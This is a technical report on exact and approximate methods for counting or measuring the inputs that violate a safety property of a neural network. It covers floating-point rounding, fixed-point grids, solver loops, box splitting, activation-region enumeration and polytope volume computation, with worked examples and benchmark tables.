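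The φ2 box contains about 1.7 × 10³⁷ representable inputs, too many to add up their weights one by one. A method that splits the box into wholly safe and wholly violating parts could add up the weights in each violating part, but that total equals the part's volume, apart from small errors at the edges. Multiplying the part's side lengths gives the volume directly, without using the floating-point grid.

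### Fixed-point numbers and decimal grids

Fixed-point inputs need no weights because they are evenly spaced. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) define fixed-point numbers with f fractional bits as the multiples n/2ᶠ that fit into the available bits, so neighbouring values are always 2⁻ᶠ apart. With 8 fractional bits, there are 256 values from 0 up to but not including 1, and 128 of them are at least 0.5. A plain count for the one-input example then gives 50%, the same as the volume fraction. Brightness values in digital images are also evenly spaced, usually at multiples of 1/255.

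The floating-point numbers also contain an evenly spaced grid, the multiples of 2⁻²⁴. Goualard shows that no method can draw more than 2²⁴ evenly spaced 32-bit values between 0 and 1, which is 2/127, or 1.57%, of all the 32-bit values in that range. According to Saad and Lee, PyTorch's standard random function, torch.rand, reaches exactly this share. Testing the one-input example on random inputs from PyTorch will therefore find violations in about half of the draws rather than in 1 of 127. Such sampling estimates the volume fraction, even though the computer handles only floating-point numbers.

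Marzari and colleagues' proposal refers to decimal digits, so one can read it as describing an even grid. With 32-bit inputs, this grid can use at most seven decimal places. A step of 10⁻⁷ is wider than the largest gap between stored values below 1, so all grid points remain distinct, but with a step of 10⁻⁸, about six neighbouring grid points near 1 would round to the same stored value. The seven-digit grid has 10,000,001 values per input, and its violation rate is close to the volume fraction unless the boundary is extremely intricate. On this reading, the proposal is a reasonable way to approximate volume. But the grid leaves out about 99% of the 32-bit values between 0 and 1, so its count is not the number of representable inputs that violate the property.

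Decimal grids are also inexact, because a binary format cannot hold most decimals exactly. *Floating-point Numbers*, a manual page for the numerical computing system Octave, gives the example of 0.1, which the 64-bit format stores as a slightly larger number. On a grid from 0 to 1 with step 0.01, only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are exact. The other 96 points move slightly, which matters when a grid point lies on the boundary of the violating region.

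This happens in the band network, whose violating inputs lie strictly between 0.51 and 0.59. The table gives its violation count at step 0.01 for three ways of storing the numbers.

| Numbers used | Violation count | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact decimals throughout | 7 of 101 | 6.9% |
| 64-bit inputs, exact constants in the network | 9 of 101 | 8.9% |
| 64-bit inputs and 64-bit constants | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

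In the 64-bit format, 0.51 rounds up slightly and 0.59 rounds down slightly, so both points enter the violating band and the count rises from 7 to 9. Rounding the network's constants, 0.55 and 0.04, also moves the band up slightly, so the point at 0.51 drops out again. These changes are all smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, but on a grid this coarse, each point that enters or leaves the band changes the rate by one percentage point.

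### Rounding inside the network

The subtractions in the band network happen to be exact, so only the stored numbers cause errors there. In most networks, the arithmetic adds more errors because the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, a smooth activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). For positive x, its exact value rises with x. At x = 15, 32-bit arithmetic correctly gives 15/16 = 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, it rounds the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381, and the result falls to 0.93749994. If a property forbids outputs below 0.9375 for inputs of at least 15, the exact function never violates it, but the 32-bit program does for at least one input.

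Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic in the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several other leading tools that do so. A counting method that calls such a verifier makes the same assumption. Even if it restricts the inputs to values a machine can store, its count describes an idealised network evaluated at those points.

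Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat the idealised network and the deployed one as different functions. The deployed network accepts only inputs that floating-point numbers can represent, and its outputs depend on the precision, the hardware, the software library and the order of additions. Order matters because floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves holds for the idealised network, and practically sound if every such property also holds for the deployed one.

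Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. Interval analysis, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in a network, remains sound for a deployed network if it uses the same order of operations and the same precision as that network. This guarantee is lost if the order is unknown or changes from run to run. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on specially constructed networks, and none was practically sound.

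For counting, this means that a deployed network and its exact counterpart can have different violating inputs, even among the inputs a machine can represent. Some inputs near the boundary can change from satisfying the property to violating it, or the reverse. If the order of operations varies, the same input may violate the property in one run and satisfy it in the next, so the violation count is no longer well defined. One then has to decide whether to count all inputs that can violate the property or only those that always do. The definition of safety that Szász and colleagues use requires every possible output to be safe, which corresponds to the larger count.

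### How many inputs can change sides?

Murray's experiments indicate roughly how close to the boundary an input must be for rounding to matter. They test robustness certificates, which are proofs that no input within a given distance of an image gets a different classification. The tool that produced the certificates assumes exact arithmetic in the network. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that contradict the certificates when three ordinarily trained image classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic. The search found such pairs only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none when it started from real test images, allowed only 8-bit brightness values and used the standard distances for these classifiers.

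For ordinary 32-bit networks, this suggests that rounding matters only in a very thin layer along the boundary of the violating region. A count on a grid with step 0.001 would change only if grid points fell in that layer. They do in the band network because its boundary lies at round decimals, but trained weights will rarely produce such a boundary. With 16-bit numbers, the distances in Murray's search rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, so the affected layer could be thicker than the grid step.

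Ordinary training is an important condition here. Murray also altered the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates at the standard distance. For altered versions of two other classifiers, it found counterexamples to 204 and 370 certificates. An exact-arithmetic analysis cannot distinguish such a network from a harmless one.

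Murray remedies this by calculating a separate limit on the rounding error. The original tool uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. It certifies an image if the winning class's lead is larger than any change possible within the permitted distance. Murray's version also requires the lead to cover the largest rounding error possible at any input within that distance. This version is sound for any deployment that follows standard floating-point rules, although special hardware may not.

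As a result, some images lose their certificates. For the handwritten digits, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies falls from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raises it to 27.52%. None of the networks loses any certificates when the deployed network uses 64-bit arithmetic.

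A limit on the rounding error would also help with counting. Suppose that the exact and deployed outputs never differ by more than δ, and that an output below 0 is a violation. Then every input with an exact output below −δ violates the property in deployment, and every input that violates it in deployment has an exact output below δ. Counting in exact arithmetic with the threshold at −δ therefore gives a lower bound on the deployed count, and counting with the threshold at δ gives an upper bound. For the band network, δ = 10⁻⁶, which is chosen to cover the storage errors as well, gives bounds of 7 and 9, and the 64-bit count is 8. The same argument works for volumes, where the difference between the two bounds is the volume of the region in which rounding could change whether an input violates the property.

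### Tools that model floating-point arithmetic

Several verifiers account for a network's rounding. Murray names DeepZ and DeepPoly, which propagate bounds through the layers, and FMIPVerify, which translates the network into an optimisation problem. Like Murray's own tool, they are all designed to prove that a property holds, and none returns a violation count.

Another approach is to treat the network as an ordinary program and apply general software verifiers to it. These tools can model each floating-point operation bit by bit, but so far they perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Each verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so these tools do not count violating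 inputs either.

*TorchLean* (2026) works on the problem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic, with its rounding rules and special values, that can be both run and used in proofs. That a particular processor behaves like the model is a separate assumption. A proof about the deployed network's violation count could build on such a model, but the model doesn't include a way to count violations.

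The closest tool to a counter for floating-point programs is pact, which comes from outside neural network verification. Shaw and Meel (2025) present it in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*. Pact estimates how many solutions a logical formula has. It divides the possible solutions into random cells of roughly equal size, uses a solver to list the solutions in one small cell, and multiplies the number it finds by the number of cells. The median of many such estimates lies within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability. The formula may contain floating-point arithmetic, so in principle it could describe a network, including its rounding.

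However, pact counts strings of bits. If those strings are the 32-bit inputs themselves, each representable value counts once, and the one-input example again gives a rate of about 1 in 127. One could avoid this by counting the values of a 24-bit whole number i and setting the input to i/2²⁴ within the formula. The inputs would then be evenly spaced, and the network's arithmetic would still round as it does in deployment. Scale is a larger obstacle, as pact finished 456 of the 3,119 test formulas Shaw and Meel ran it on, compared with 83 for the best earlier tool. They describe applications to attacks on vehicle control systems, reachable paths in software, failing program assertions and information leaks, but not to neural networks.

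## When can every violating grid point be counted exactly?

The simplest exact method is to run the network on every grid point and count the violations. This takes seconds for the toy networks above, whose grids have at most about a million points. But a grid over five inputs between 0 and 1, with a step of 0.001, has about 10¹⁵ points.

Exact counters avoid checking every grid point in two ways. Some use a solver to find the violating points one at a time, so their running time depends mainly on the number of violations. Others split the input box into parts that are entirely safe or entirely violating, so their running time depends mainly on the size of the boundary between safe and violating regions.

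### One solver call per violation

A solver loop can count the violating grid points exactly with any solver that returns a violating point whenever one exists. Each time the solver returns a point, the loop records it, adds a condition that excludes it, and calls the solver again. When the solver returns UNSAT, no violating points remain, and the number recorded is the exact count. With V violating points, the loop makes V + 1 calls. For the band network at step 0.01, with exact decimals, it makes 8 calls to count 7 violations.

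This formula does not depend on the size of the grid. Counting ten violations takes eleven calls whether the grid has a thousand points or 10¹⁵, although each call may be harder on the larger grid. A finer grid raises the number of calls only if it adds violating points, as it does for any violating region with positive volume.

The last call is often the slowest, because the solver has to prove that no violating points remain. Marzari and colleagues timed single calls of α,β-CROWN, a leading decision verifier, on five ACAS Xu networks with the property φ2. It took about 8 seconds to find a violation in each of three networks, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. One of the first three, network 2.7, has about 4.9 billion violating points on the three-digit grid, by the earlier estimate. At 8 seconds per point, a solver loop would need more than 1,200 years to count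 them.

Even far smaller counts can be too large for a solver loop. Shaw and Meel wrote one to check the accuracy of their randomized counter, pact, and ran it on the same 3,119 test formulas, all of which had at least 500 solutions. With a limit of one hour per formula, the loop finished only 9. Adding formulas with 100 to 500 solutions brought the total number of exact counts to 64.

The loop can also count the safe points and subtract that number from the total, which is easy to compute for a box. Counting whichever kind of point is rarer takes fewer calls. If 374 of 3 billion points violate the property, counting violations takes 375 calls, while counting safe points takes almost 3 billion.

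A loop that stops early still gives a lower bound on the violation count, because every point it has recorded is a violation and no point is recorded twice. The bound does not indicate how many violations remain.

### Counting in fixed-point networks

*Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* (Downing, Eiers and colleagues, 2024) presents VerQ2, the most developed use of the solver loop for networks with more than binary precision. VerQ2 handles quantized networks, in which all inputs, weights and intermediate values are fixed-point numbers. In the experiments, each number has eight bits, four of them fractional, so the possible values are the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. The network's number format determines the grid, so nobody has to choose a step size.

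VerQ2 first breaks the problem up by symbolic execution. It treats the network as a program with unknown inputs and follows every path that some permitted input can take. Each hidden unit has up to three branches. If the weighted sum is at or below 0, the unit outputs 0. If the sum is at or above the largest value the format can hold, the unit outputs that value. Otherwise, the unit outputs the rounded sum. Before following a branch, VerQ2 uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to check whether any permitted input takes it. Each complete path ends in a leaf, which holds the conditions an input must meet to reach it. Every permitted input reaches exactly one leaf, so the violation counts at the leaves add up to the total.

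Rounding is the difficult part. The product of two numbers with four fractional bits has eight, and the network has to round it back to four. VerQ2 describes this with whole numbers by dropping the binary point, so that 0.75 becomes 12 and 0.3125 becomes 5. Their product is 60, in units of 1/256. Dividing by 16 gives 3.75, which rounds to 4, or 0.25 in the original units. In general, a sum e rounds to the whole number n exactly when

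16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8.

In the example, 56 ≤ 60 < 72. For each unit that passes on a rounded value, VerQ2 adds a new variable n and these two inequalities. The resulting linear inequalities over whole numbers describe the rounded network exactly. Since the inputs determine every n, the extra variables do not change the number of solutions.

Rounding makes the solutions harder to count. Without it, every hidden value on a path would be a linear formula in the inputs, so a leaf with two varying inputs would be a problem in two variables, but rounding can raise that number to dozens. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *An Exhaustive DPLL Approach to Model Counting over Integer Linear Constraints*, note that Barvinok's algorithm, the classic method for counting the whole-number points in a polytope, scales poorly beyond 15 variables. That probably explains why two counters based on it, Barvinok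 and LattE, failed to finish even simple leaves within an hour when Downing and colleagues tried them.

In the worst case, a network with N hidden and output units needs 3ᴺ solver calls, because each unit has three branches. A network with 30 hidden units and two outputs could need almost 2 × 10¹⁵. The actual number is far lower when the permitted region is small, because most units then have only one possible branch. VerQ2 avoids some calls by tracking the sign of each value, which often rules out a branch immediately. It also reuses known inputs, since an input that reaches a unit must take one of its branches, and that branch then needs no further check. Together, these two shortcuts made VerQ2 1.43 times as fast on networks that detect Parkinson's disease and 1.13 times as fast on networks for breast cancer.

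### Choosing a counter for each step

VerQ2 counts once over all the permitted inputs and again at the leaves. Downing and colleagues compared a Z3 solver loop with the counter ABC on small networks that classify iris flowers. ABC builds an automaton that accepts exactly the solutions, then counts them without listing them.

| Task | Z3 in a loop | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs, four inputs varying by up to 0.1 | 2.92 s | 0.01 s |
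| Permitted inputs, four inputs varying by up to 0.2 | 80.38 s | 0.01 s |
| Leaves, average over 16 networks | 48.67 s | 265.08 s |

Doubling the radius in four dimensions multiplies the number of permitted points by about 16, but Z3 took 28 times as long, probably because each point found adds a condition to every later call. ABC's time did not change, since the conditions on the inputs are simple.

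At the leaves, the conditions are long and have few solutions, which favours the loop. But Z3 was not better on every network. On a network with three hidden layers of 15 units, it gave an exact count in only 1 of 10 tests, while ABC did so in all 10. Downing and colleagues chose ABC for the permitted inputs and Z3 for the leaves.

The leaf tests let two inputs vary between 0 and 1. At a step of 1/16, each input has 17 values, so the grid has only 289 points. Running the network on all of them would have taken a fraction of a second. The tests are a reasonable way to choose between counters, but symbolic counting is worthwhile only on much larger grids.

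### What VerQ2 found

Downing and colleagues used VerQ2 to compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. For one patient, they let two of the measurements take any value from −1 to 1, which gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of them and network B misclassified 273. Over 11 such regions, however, B classified more inputs correctly on average (95.4%, versus 90.4% for A), so a ranking based on an exact count in one region may reverse in others.

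The larger experiments let 11 measurements vary by up to 0.2, so each had seven or eight possible values. These are three results for a network with two hidden layers of 15 units.

| Permitted inputs | Violations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3,373,232,128 | 0 | exact |
| 2,951,578,112 | 374 | exact |
| 3,855,122,432 | at least 10,179 | unfinished |

The 374 violations amount to about 0.000013% of the region.

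VerQ2 gave 119 exact results in 160 tests on 16 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per test. These results took about a minute on average. Downing and colleagues estimate that running the network on every input would have taken 22 to 25 hours, more than a thousand times as long.

Two facts weaken this comparison. The exact count was above zero in only 5 of the 119 tests. In the other 114 it was zero, and a decision verifier would have shown the same thing by returning UNSAT. The estimated time for running every input is also based on about 30 microseconds per input, which is slow for networks this small. The network in the table needs fewer than 600 multiplications per input, or under 2 trillion for a region of 3 billion inputs. A modern graphics card could in principle do that in seconds.

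The 41 unfinished tests show how weak a lower bound can be. Downing and colleagues ran the same tests with their own version of Provero, a sampling tool that decides with 99% confidence whether the violating share lies above or below a threshold. In the unfinished tests, Provero's upper limit on the share of correctly classified inputs was on average 5.6 percentage points below VerQ2's. The violating share must therefore have averaged at least 5.6%, or about 170 million violations in a region of 3 billion inputs. A loop that found ten violations per second would need more than six months to list them.

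Downing and colleagues describe VerQ2's limit as "not much higher" than Provero's. That is fair for an additive error, but a count in the tens of thousands misses nearly all of the true violations. Sampling is weak when violations are rare. In the tests that VerQ2 finished, Provero's estimate of the violating share was still a range about 0.2 percentage points wide after 30 minutes. In a region of 3 billion inputs, that range covers almost 6 million points, so Provero cannot distinguish 374 violations from none.

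### Splitting the box

When violations are common, it is better to count them in blocks. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues first uses a decision verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation. If there is none, the box adds zero to the count. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the box contains a safe point. If there is none, every point in the box is a violation, and the algorithm adds the number of points, found by multiplying the number of values along each side. If the box contains both violations and safe points, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half.

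If the violations fill exactly one half of a box, splitting the box once can be enough to count them, whether that half contains a hundred points or a billion. The solver loop would need a separate call for each point.

On a grid, the two halves of a split box must not share any points, or the algorithm would count some twice. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a later version of the paper by Boetius and colleagues, gives a rule for whole-number inputs. The rule splits the box at the midpoint, then rounds the lower half's upper limit down and the upper half's lower limit up. The splitting always ends, because a box with a single point cannot contain both a violation and a safe point.

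The verifier may also treat the box as a region of real numbers. If it proves that the whole region is safe or that the whole region is violating, the same holds for every grid point inside. This can take extra work because the verifier may find a violation between the grid points of a box whose grid points are all safe. The algorithm then has to keep splitting the box, if necessary down to single points.

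Marzari and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2023 on randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and on ACAS Xu. They used BaB, a 2018 tool, as the verifier.

| Network | Inputs | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-input network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 minutes |
| Second two-input network | 2 | 55.22% | 196 minutes |
| Third two-input network | 2 | 68.05% | 210 minutes |
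| Three five-input networks | 5 | unfinished | over 24 hours |
| One ten-input network | 10 | unfinished | over 24 hours |
| 34 ACAS Xu networks, property φ2 | 5 | unfinished | over 24 hours |

The running time depends much more on the number of inputs than on the number of violations. The five-input and ten-input networks have hidden layers the same size as those of the two-input networks, but the algorithm did not finish on any of them within a day. Among the two-input networks, the time does not rise with the number of violations. The slowest network has the lowest violation rate, and the one with the highest rate took about as long as the others.

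More than three hours is also a long time for a network with two inputs. Running the network on every point of a grid with step 0.001 would take half a minute, even at 30 microseconds per point. Splitting is therefore the wrong method if one only wants the count on such a grid. However, a verifier that works with real numbers also covers the inputs between the grid points, which testing points cannot do.

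### Why the boundary determines the cost

Splitting the input box quickly settles the parts far from the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Most of the work is near the boundary, where a sub-box must be very small to lie wholly on one side.

Suppose the boundary is the diagonal of a square with 1,024 grid cells along each side. Halving the square in both directions gives four quarters, and the diagonal runs through the inside of only two of them. The algorithm can settle the other two and then divide the two on the diagonal in the same way. After ten rounds, it has examined about 4,000 quarters and reached single cells. The diagonal runs through 1,024 of the grid's 1,048,576 cells.

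In d dimensions with s cells along each axis, a slanted flat boundary crosses a number of cells proportional to sᵈ⁻¹, for the same reason that the number of uncertain cells was proportional to sᵈ⁻¹ in the earlier analysis of the grid step. The table shows the effect for s = 1,000, assuming the boundary crosses exactly sᵈ⁻¹ cells and the verifier takes one millisecond to settle each.

| Inputs | All cells | Cells on the boundary | Time for the boundary |
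|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 1 second |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 32 years |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

Splitting always reduces the number of cells to visit by a factor of about s. When s is 1,000, this leaves a thousand cells out of a million with two inputs, but still a trillion with five. Each further input multiplies the number of boundary cells by another thousand, so a verifier that is a thousand times faster can handle only one more input in the same time.

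In their later paper on scaling, Marzari and colleagues give a lower estimate of about 28 hours for a network with five inputs and 12 splits in each dimension, based on 5 × 2¹² boxes at 5 seconds each. This adds the interval counts for the five axes instead of multiplying them. Twelve halvings divide each axis into 4,096 intervals, so a flat boundary across the input region meets on the order of 4,096⁴ boxes, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. At 5 seconds each, these would take more than 40 million years. If the count for a network finishes within hours, the network must therefore have a much smaller boundary or need far fewer splits along some axes.

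### How some larger networks became feasible

The same paper shows that such networks exist. The improved tool, ProVe_SLR, produced the exact ACAS Xu shares quoted earlier. Marzari and colleagues compared it with plain splitting on seven networks, and plain splitting finished none of them within 24 hours.

| Networks | Inputs | Time with ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|
| Three ACAS Xu networks, property φ2 | 5 | 4 h 35 min to 12 h 21 min |
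| Three robot navigation networks | 9 | 3 h 12 min to 4 h 20 min |
| One robot navigation network | 13 | 5 h 41 min |

ProVe_SLR gains speed by checking all boxes at the same depth of splitting in parallel on a graphics card and by computing tighter limits on the network's output. Simple interval arithmetic doesn't track how each unit depends on the inputs. When the sum going into a ReLU unit can be either negative or positive, ProVe_SLR instead bounds the unit's output between two linear functions of the inputs. With tighter limits, it can settle larger boxes, so it needs fewer splits.

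A decision verifier benefits even more from such techniques, because it can stop at the first violation, whereas a counter has to settle every box. The number of violations again did not determine the time. The slowest of the seven networks, ACAS Xu 4.9, has the smallest violating share, 0.15%.

A robot network with 13 inputs finished sooner than two of the three networks with five, although the table of boundary cells suggests it should take longer. The shape of the permitted box probably explains this. Marzari and colleagues give the limits of one robot property with nine inputs. Seven are distance readings that vary by 0.05 or less, and the other two, the direction and distance of the goal, vary by 0.8. The output usually changes little across a range as narrow as 0.05, so the algorithm rarely has to split it. The φ2 box is also narrow in three of its five dimensions. The running time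 therefore depends on how many inputs the algorithm has to split, which can be far fewer than the network has.

ProVe_SLR adds up the volumes of the violating boxes instead of counting their grid points, so these timings apply only indirectly to grid counting. A grid version could run the same tests on each box and stop splitting at single points.

### Faster verifiers and newer counters

The splitting algorithm can use any complete verifier, so progress in decision verifiers can improve on the 2023 timings. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) names α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT as the top two tools at the 2025 neural network verification competition, and uses both as interchangeable components. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer verifier that searches for violations with an optimisation method that represents each ReLU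 unit exactly. Every solution it finds is a valid violation, so the verifier can deal quickly with unsafe parts of the search. A counter using this verifier would check faster whether a box contains a violation, but it would still need to split many mixed boxes along the boundary.

Better splits can reduce the number of boxes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample points in an undecided box, favoring those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the box along the apparent boundary, and check each part with a verifier. Their method is up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound, which splits without such guidance. It computes a range for a probability, so it can stop when the undecided part is small enough. An exact counter would have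 to follow the boundary down to single grid points. With 1,000 cells per axis, each extra input multiplies the number of cells by 1,000, so it would take three tenfold speedups to offset one extra input.

The most relevant advance for methods like VerQ2 is in counting the whole-number solutions of linear inequalities, a problem that arises at VerQ2's leaves. EDPLLSim, the counter that Zhang, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, first simplifies the inequalities. If they then split into groups that share no variables, it counts the solutions for each group separately and multiplies the counts. Otherwise, it picks a variable, tries each of its values and adds up the counts. It also stores the results for systems it has already solved.

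Given one hour per problem, EDPLLSim solved 1,718 of 2,840 random problems with 5 to 20 variables. The best competing counter solved 1,470, and Barvinok solved 1,105. EDPLLSim also solved all 4,131 problems from applications such as program analysis and scheduling, taking 0.08 seconds on average. One of these problems had 17 variables and 272 inequalities, and no other counter in the comparison solved it within an hour.

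These results may not carry over to neural networks. No inequality in the application problems involves more than four variables, which makes it easier to find separate groups. In a fully connected network, the sum at a hidden unit usually involves every active unit in the previous layer, so the inequalities rarely split into separate groups. VerQ2's leaves would be a good test for the new counter.

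Fixed-point arithmetic can also be translated into a Boolean formula over individual bits, which makes it possible to use counters built for such formulas. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, present one of the newest, Ganak2. They list neural network verification as one use of these counters but also call scalability a fundamental challenge.

When exact counting fails, people turn to randomized counters. One of these, pact, makes a number of solver calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of variables counted over. For binarized networks, the counter in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* gave certified approximate counts for 86% of the test queries, compared with 4% for the best earlier method.

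### A rule of thumb

If the network is small and the grid has no more than a few billion points, the best exact method is usually to run the network on every point. In principle, a graphics card that does ten trillion multiplications per second would need only minutes even for the three-digit grid of φ2, which has 208 billion points.

On larger grids, whether the solver loop or splitting is better depends on how the violations are arranged. The loop needs one call to find a single violating point among 3 billion, while splitting needs about 32 halvings, with up to two questions for each half, to isolate it. Splitting is better for a solid block of violations because few of them are on the block's edge. For example, a square block with 300 points on each side contains 90,000 violations, but only about 1,200 are on its edge.

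The solver loop therefore suits rare, scattered violations, up to perhaps ten thousand, on a grid of any size, provided the solver can prove at the end that none are left. Splitting suits large, compact violating regions when only two or three inputs need fine splitting, even if the network has several more that barely vary. With five inputs that all vary widely, a solid region 100 points across contains 10 billion violations and can have around a billion points on its surface, so neither method can finish counting it in a reasonable time.

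## What does it take to compute the volume exactly?

With real-valued inputs, the solver loop fails even on a two-input network. Each call returns one violating point, and forbidding that point leaves the volume of the violating region unchanged. If the region covers a third of the input square, it still covers a third after a billion calls, and infinitely many violating points remain.

To finish, the loop has to rule out a whole region at each step, which it can do by excluding every input with the same activation pattern as the point it just found. A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, so this loop always ends. The alternative is to split the input box into smaller boxes. Splitting also always ends on a grid, but it usually doesn't over the real numbers.

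### Adding up polytopes

Once the on/off pattern of the units is fixed, each unit's weighted sum is a linear formula in the inputs. This sum must be at least 0 for a unit that is on and below 0 for a unit that is off. Together with the limits of the input box and the forbidden output condition, these inequalities define one polytope of violating inputs. The violating volume is the sum of the volumes of these polytopes over all patterns.

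Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that computes

y = ½ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and suppose that an output below 0 counts as a violation. Each unit switches on or off along one diagonal of the square, so the diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern.

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Violating part of the triangle | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
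| off | off | ½ | none | 0 |
| on | off | 3/2 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 3/2 | 1/16 |
| off | on | ½ − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > ½ | 1/16 |
| on | on | 3/2 − 2x₁ | x₁ > ¾ | 3/16 |

The areas add up to 5/16, so the volume fraction is exactly 31.25%. A solver loop that forbids patterns would need four calls, one for each of the three violating patterns and a last one that returns UNSAT.

A program can find each polygon's area by cutting it into triangles and adding up their areas. With both units on, the violating polygon has corners at (¾, ¼), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (¾, ¾). A cut from (¾, ¼) to (1, 1) leaves triangles with areas of 1/8 and 1/16. In d dimensions, the pieces are simplices, which have d + 1 corners. A simplex's volume is the absolute value of the determinant of the d edge vectors from one corner, divided by d!.

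*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this decomposition for random inputs. It divides the input space of a ReLU network into polytopes, divides those into simplices, and integrates a polynomial probability density over each simplex. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the density is constant and the result is the volume fraction.

### The number of patterns

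The method needs a list of every pattern that occurs within the input box. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) computes such lists for small image classifiers. For each conceivable pattern of the first layer, the program uses linear programming to look for an input that produces it. If one exists, the program adds the units of the next layer one at a time and checks whether each unit's boundary cuts the region of inputs that produce the pattern.

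The networks had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 units and between 196 and 784 inputs. The largest had more than a hundred million regions. Running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, and adding two units to each layer multiplied that number by about ten. For one network with 15 units per layer, the search had 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks, which took an average of 43 seconds each. That is about 16 days for one processor, or four hours for the 99 that Drammis and colleagues used. If the tenfold growth continued, a network with 25 units per layer would have around 10¹³ regions.

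Drammis and colleagues computed no volumes, and their networks have far more inputs than ACAS Xu. Fewer inputs mean fewer patterns, because 50 lines can cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. A small input box also reduces the number of patterns, as it did for VerQ2.

There is no quick general way to find out in advance how many regions a network has. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting activation regions is #P-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in #P, for networks with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a set of hyperplanes through the origin and builds a network with one unit for each. The network's regions are exactly the cells that the hyperplanes cut the space into, and counting those cells was already known to be #P-complete.

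This result concerns the number of pieces, and a program might find the volume without listing them all. Some activation regions have no volume, and neighbouring regions can share the same linear formula. In one example from Stargalla and colleagues, a network with two inputs has seven activation regions, but only five have positive area, and the function has only three linear pieces. Working with those three pieces would reduce the computation, but finding such savings is hard in general. With two hidden layers, deciding whether the function has more than one linear piece is already NP-complete. With three or more, under common complexity assumptions, no efficient method can approximate the number of pieces even within an exponential factor.

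### The cost of each volume

Even a single polytope's volume can be slow to compute exactly in high dimensions. A standard way of cutting a d-dimensional cube into simplices produces d! pieces, which is 120 in five dimensions and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ in twenty. Other exact methods avoid some of this work, but the general problem is #P-hard, so researchers often settle for estimates. For example, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the volume covered by an activation pattern.

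The most capable recent tool for computing volumes of logical formulas is ttc, by Shaw and colleagues. It describes the solution set as a union of polytopes that may overlap, estimates the volume of each, and uses random points to avoid counting the overlaps twice. Their illustration has two squares, each with an area of 400, that overlap in an area of 100. Suppose the tool keeps one random point per 10 units of area. The first square then gets about 40 points. The tool deletes the roughly 10 points that also lie inside the second square, then adds about 40 new points for that square. This leaves about 70 points, which represent an area of about 700, the true area of the union.

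Allowing overlaps can greatly shorten the description. In one case, an earlier technique that required disjoint polytopes turned a natural description with 7 overlapping polytopes into one with 20,595. For the two-unit network above, an input violates the property exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 3/2, x₁ − x₂ > ½ or x₁ > ¾. These three overlapping regions have areas of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, and subtracting the two overlaps of 3/32 each from their sum gives 5/16 again. However, a layer of k such units can require up to 2ᵏ − 1 conditions, so allowing overlaps does not remove the exponential growth.

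Shaw and colleagues tested ttc on 1,131 formulas, with an hour for each.

| Tool | Result | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| ttc, ε = 0.8 | estimate | 1,112 |
| polyvest | estimate | 145 |
| vinci | exact volume | 142 |

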